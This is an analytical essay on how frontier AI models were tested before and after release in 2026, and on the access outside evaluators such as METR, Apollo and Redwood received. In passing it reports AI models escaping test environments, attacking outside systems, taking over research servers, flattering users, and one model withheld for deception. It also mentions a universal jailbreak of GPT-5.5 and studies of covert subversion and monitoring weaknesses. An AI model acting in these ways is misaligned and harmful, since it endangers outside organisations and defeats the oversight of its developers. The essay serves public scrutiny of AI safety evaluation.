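A rough calculation shows how much automation would have to speed up testing to make up for a shorter search. According to TechBriefly (2025), one of the testers said that GPT-4's worrying abilities were discovered only after two months. If finding such an ability takes two months on average, with an equal chance of success each day, a six-month search will find it 95% of the time, but a one-week search only 11% of the time. Automation that makes the search ten times as fast raises the one-week figure to 69%. To match the six-month search, the one-week search would have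 to be about 26 times as fast.

A shorter test period doesn't have to weaken checks for dangers a developer already knows about. A computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight. Once GPT-4's testers had found a dangerous ability, OpenAI could also write an automated test for it and run that test on every later model.

Automated tests are less suited to finding unknown dangers, because someone has to think of a test before a computer can run it. Two weeks after the Financial Times published its report, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's automated tests had found nothing wrong, and the only warning came from people who had talked to the model. More capable AI models may now be able to do some of this open-ended searching, which would strengthen OpenAI's case.

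The argument from automation is therefore plausible for part of the testing, but it comes from OpenAI, which benefits from it. The company could support it by publishing, for each model, how many tests it ran, how many hours its experts spent, and how often they found a problem the automated tests had missed. If that last figure fell towards zero over several releases, a test period of a few days would be much easier to defend.

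### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring. His office says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

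The state wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them. The state also alleges that the company's promises about safety were deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Pusateri, as replying that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

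No court has ruled on these allegations, and the complaint is one side's argument, written to win the case. Like the emails, the suit is mainly about the conditions in which OpenAI ran its tests, although the claim about deceptive promises could raise the question of what the company knew and didn't disclose. The suit may be most useful as evidence later, because if it goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. That would show whether the emails about the release date were typical.

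Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and says the company has not answered its detailed questions about the attacks.

### When the tests stopped a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, reportedly said that the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, and was more deceptive. The cancellation contradicts what sceptics of in-house testing predict, because OpenAI's own staff ran the tests and the company gave up a launch after bad results while racing its competitors.

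However, OpenAI made the decision when releasing the model would have been unusually risky for its reputation. In mid-August, people had heard of the Hugging Face attack but it was not yet a huge story, according to the writer Jasmine Sun in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. By mid-September, worries about AI safety had merged with wider public anger at AI companies. California was investigating, and OpenAI announced its decision the day before the heads of the AI companies were due to meet President Trump. Pressure from officials and the public favoured caution here, though in cases of selective testing it is usually a reason to hurry.

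Bad test results and public pressure probably both contributed to OpenAI's decision to hold back Astra. The results must have mattered to some extent, because OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have held back both. But having Sol to sell also made it cheaper to give up Astra. It is impossible to know what OpenAI would have done with the same results a year earlier, and the GPT-4o update is a poor guide because its numbers were good and only the testers' impressions were bad.

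OpenAI's decision in September to pause training of its most advanced models is weaker evidence that tests can stop a release. It followed an accident in which a model got through new safeguards and onto the internet. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the delay and the pause a good decision in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She explained that the models have become so capable that developers find it hard to keep tests of them under control. If she is right, a pause means that the company can't safely run its tests, rather than that a model has failed one.

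Much the same applies to Anthropic, which paused some of its riskier training and outside cybersecurity tests that summer. Its models had also escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. The pauses were more than gestures, since both companies lost time against their competitors. But both acted after their models had done something wrong outside the laboratory, when carrying on as before would have been hard to defend.

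A release that a company stopped in a quiet month, under a rule it wrote before seeing the results, would be much better evidence. Such cases may exist without outsiders knowing. A developer that finds a fault in March and launches in May instead of April has little reason to announce it, and satisfied employees have no reason to leak it. The public record of in-house testing therefore probably includes too few successes, just as inquiries into disasters leave out the projects that went well.

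## What outside evaluators of AI models were allowed to test

Outside evaluators have less reason than a company's staff to keep quiet about a bad result, but they test AI models at the developer's invitation. The developer decides which version they get, how much time they have, what else they may see and what they may publish. Each of these terms can affect what they find as much as the pump firm's choice of prototype and temperature did.

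The developer also decides what outside evaluators are invited to test. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that some developers brought outside researchers into pre-release evaluations mainly where this fitted the company's own risk priorities. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says developers may involve outsiders when, and as deeply as, is most likely to produce useful results. That is sensible if qualified evaluators are scarce, but it also lets a developer avoid asking outsiders to test for a danger it would rather not measure. Evaluators have more freedom once they are invited. OpenAI says outside teams use their own methods in its open-ended tests.

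### GPT-5.5's final safeguards

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI still offered a version to the general public, relying on safeguards that made the model refuse dangerous hacking requests unless they came from people the company had vetted.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards before OpenAI released the model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, and that in its own campaigns with outside testers, the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not properly test that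 version.

The institute's result therefore describes safeguards that OpenAI had since changed. For the safeguards customers got, the public has only OpenAI's account of tests it organised itself. Blocking known jailbreaks is also a weaker result than withstanding a search for new ones. If experts got through the old safeguards in six hours, a customer would want to know how long the new ones would take them, and replaying old attacks doesn't show that.

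A late fix often leaves little time for a retest, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI was avoiding a second failure. Transformer also notes that the updated safeguards may be robust, and that OpenAI monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors of an earlier model, o3, both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, which would have let them compare versions.

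### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they reached the developer's cap on requests before they could finish a large or thorough evaluation.

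Suppose an evaluator can run 20 long trials a day through such a connection. That allows 300 trials in fifteen working days, but only 60 in three. If the model does something dangerous in one trial in 100, the evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 300 trials, but only a 45% chance in 60. An evaluator who sees nothing in 60 trials can put the rate below about 5%, which may not be reassuring for a model that millions of people will use.

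A short test can still reveal a serious fault, as the six-hour jailbreak did. Lack of time mainly weakens favorable results, which are the ones a developer is likely to quote.

Some limits on testing do not come from developers, and more time with the model would not remove them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a hacking benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

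The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows that an outside evaluation can depend on both time and access. Two nonprofits, METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, sent investigators to OpenAI for a planned two days. The investigators ended up spending six days there over three visits, and they received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). If they had stopped after two days, they would have drawn their conclusions from an incomplete record, perhaps without knowing it.

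The investigation was limited in scope as well as time. OpenAI also reported that, after the attack, a swarm of its agents had taken control of a cluster of its own research servers. Obsolete's *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* claims that OpenAI did not allow the investigators to look into this. The newsletter's author was promoting a book about how to stop the AI race, so the claim needs confirmation from the investigators or OpenAI.

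### Sixty-one pages and a summary

METR and Redwood also ran a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which they tested how the company monitors its own AI agents. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' company-issued devices never left the premises.

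OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it. CNA reports that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future.

Some of this secrecy was justified, because a detailed public list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to evade it. METR and Redwood also said the pilot was never meant to provide full public transparency, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. An earlier three-week exercise at Anthropic had similar terms. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report, and only some of METR's own staff received a copy, with parts removed (METR, 2026).

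The rule against disclosing redactions is harder to justify, because an evaluator can say that a passage is missing without revealing what was in it. Without that disclosure, readers can't tell whether a summary is short because material was removed or because there was little to report. The pilot's terms were stricter than the standard practice OpenAI described to Reuters in October, which lets evaluators disclose whether the company has made major redactions.

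### Why developers set limits

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their offices could carry trade secrets to competitors. Both companies may soon go public, and investors value them partly for knowledge their rivals lack. Negotiators have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express.

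Outside testing also carries security risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. In the same month, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two outside testing partners in which its models had gone beyond the intended limits of hacking tests. Testers sometimes use models with lowered safeguards, so an outside laboratory needs strong containment before a developer can responsibly give it such a model.

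Evaluators may need information that developers treat as trade secrets. Developers guard a model's architecture, or internal design, especially closely. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had warned colleagues about possible new architectures that would make models more capable but harder to understand or control (Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). An evaluator who isn't allowed to see the architecture can't easily judge that warning. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute its account and say they never received a written explanation of which information they had supposedly mishandled.

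### From pledge to contract

In September 2026, under pressure after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to allow outside evaluators much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outsiders working inside the company should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

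Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

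Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in mid-October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

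Only METR has these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, is also working with Anthropic.

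UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. The daily access may well be similar, but Anthropic chose METR and decides who moves up a tier, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

OpenAI signed AI safety agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord. METR, one of the four, will examine a reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards.

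| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A broader study of monitoring depends on agreeing its scope |
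| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks. No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length in his newsletter, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the access was nothing like an employee's. He argues that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a wider survey of misbehaviour than the one it got.

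Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR story that nobody in the programme could read the company's internal Slack messages. Under these rules, an evaluator would probably never have found the release-date emails that reached The New York Times unless someone at OpenAI had volunteered them.

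OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Some of the terms are better than the critics' summary suggests. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what an employee tells it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. But Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers will learn more from OpenAI's silence than they could in the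 summer pilot.

### One part of one model's training

In early December, a dispute over the scope of Apollo's assessment became public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had restricted the assessment to one part of a single model's training. An OpenAI employee known online as roon replied that this part was the full training run of GPT-Next, a frontier model. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), a short Arabic-language report on the exchange, adds that Nightingale considered the access insufficient and warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. On 3 December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reaffirmed the company's commitment to safety.

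Both descriptions may be accurate, because developers train a model in several stages and the complete record of just one stage can be enormous. Such a record is also close to something Apollo had asked for, since Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an earlier article arguing that outsiders should assess training runs.

The scope an evaluation needs depends on the claim being tested. Apollo set out to examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Examining a full training run could provide strong evidence about the first claim, but it can't show how a model behaved when employees later used it. If Apollo reports only on the training run, OpenAI could truthfully say that independent evaluators had found no reward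 for subversion, and many readers would take this as a judgment of the model as a whole.

The agreement let Apollo talk about the restrictions before it had any findings. Nobody similarly warned the pump firm's customers that the laboratory had tested only at 20 °C.

### Staying on their good side

Developers give evaluators access to unreleased models voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. He thought this led to the short testing periods and limited connections. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

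In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review private evidence for a joint report on the risk that AI agents would cause harm inside the companies. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR's need for good relations with companies influenced the project's design, and that METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

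METR also offered participants a "silent exit option". If this let a company leave without METR disclosing it, readers who see four names can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. In the models of disclosure, this uncertainty lets a firm with a bad result hide among firms that never tested. METR may have had to offer the option to persuade anyone to take part.

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced some of their judgement calls. Evaluators can have good motives for holding back, since a harsher report might mean that nobody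 gets to investigate the next incident, but readers still get a milder report than they would from an evaluator whom developers could not exclude.

Money is not the main problem here, unlike in Gujarat, where the plants chose and paid their auditors. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. A central fund for evaluators would therefore do little to reduce METR's dependence on companies for access.

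Evaluators that depend on a developer sometimes still criticize it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its models posed little risk from automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that Anthropic's survey of how staff used the models had too small a sample and provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic continued to work with METR. According to METR's published list of its work, Anthropic let it evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September, gave it employee-level access in October and had it review two sections of the next risk report.

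That is good evidence that a developer can tolerate criticism, but losing METR would probably embarrass a developer more than losing any other evaluator. A small firm on its first contract has much less protection against being dropped. If a developer stops working with an evaluator because it disliked a report, the decision may leave no public trace.

### Who would choose the test

Most of the proposed remedies would give evaluators better terms but still let developers decide whom to invite. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose limits and redactions. These terms would have improved the summer pilot considerably, but OpenAI could have accepted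 all of them and still confined the evaluators to a single system.

In January 2026, researchers proposed grading audits of AI developers on four assurance levels, from an audit of limited length to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. A separate proposal that month set out levels of access to the model. The deepest level, which includes examining the model's internal workings, might suit a model whose abilities had jumped suddenly. Readers could use a published grade to see how closely an evaluator had been able to look, but they still couldn't tell whether the developer had steered the evaluator towards a convenient question unless the audit rules also fixed what the auditor must examine.

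The one-page White House accord does even less to control the choice of test. It includes independent evaluation among its four measures but does not specify how the reviews should work (The Indian Express). A developer can pick a friendly evaluator and a narrow subject and still comply with the accord. A law that required an audit would have the same weakness if the developer could hire the auditor and set the terms.

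The European Union has gone furthest in taking away developers' choice of who evaluates their models and what gets tested. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission can use this power if a developer's documents aren't enough to judge whether it has complied with the law, or to investigate serious risks from the most capable models.

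However, the law lets developers release a model without waiting for such an evaluation, and its rules focus on models that developers place on the European market. Much of the recent trouble happened inside companies, during training and testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a model that works against its developer could do harm before then. The Commission would also need enough specialists to know what to ask for, as the FAA needed them with Boeing.

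The Commission could change how developers prepare even if it used its power only occasionally. A company that invites evaluators for six weeks knows which model and claims they will examine. If the Commission might test a different version or look for a different danger, the company would have less to gain from making one test go well. Carmakers also had less to gain from this once regulators began measuring exhaust on roads they had not announced.
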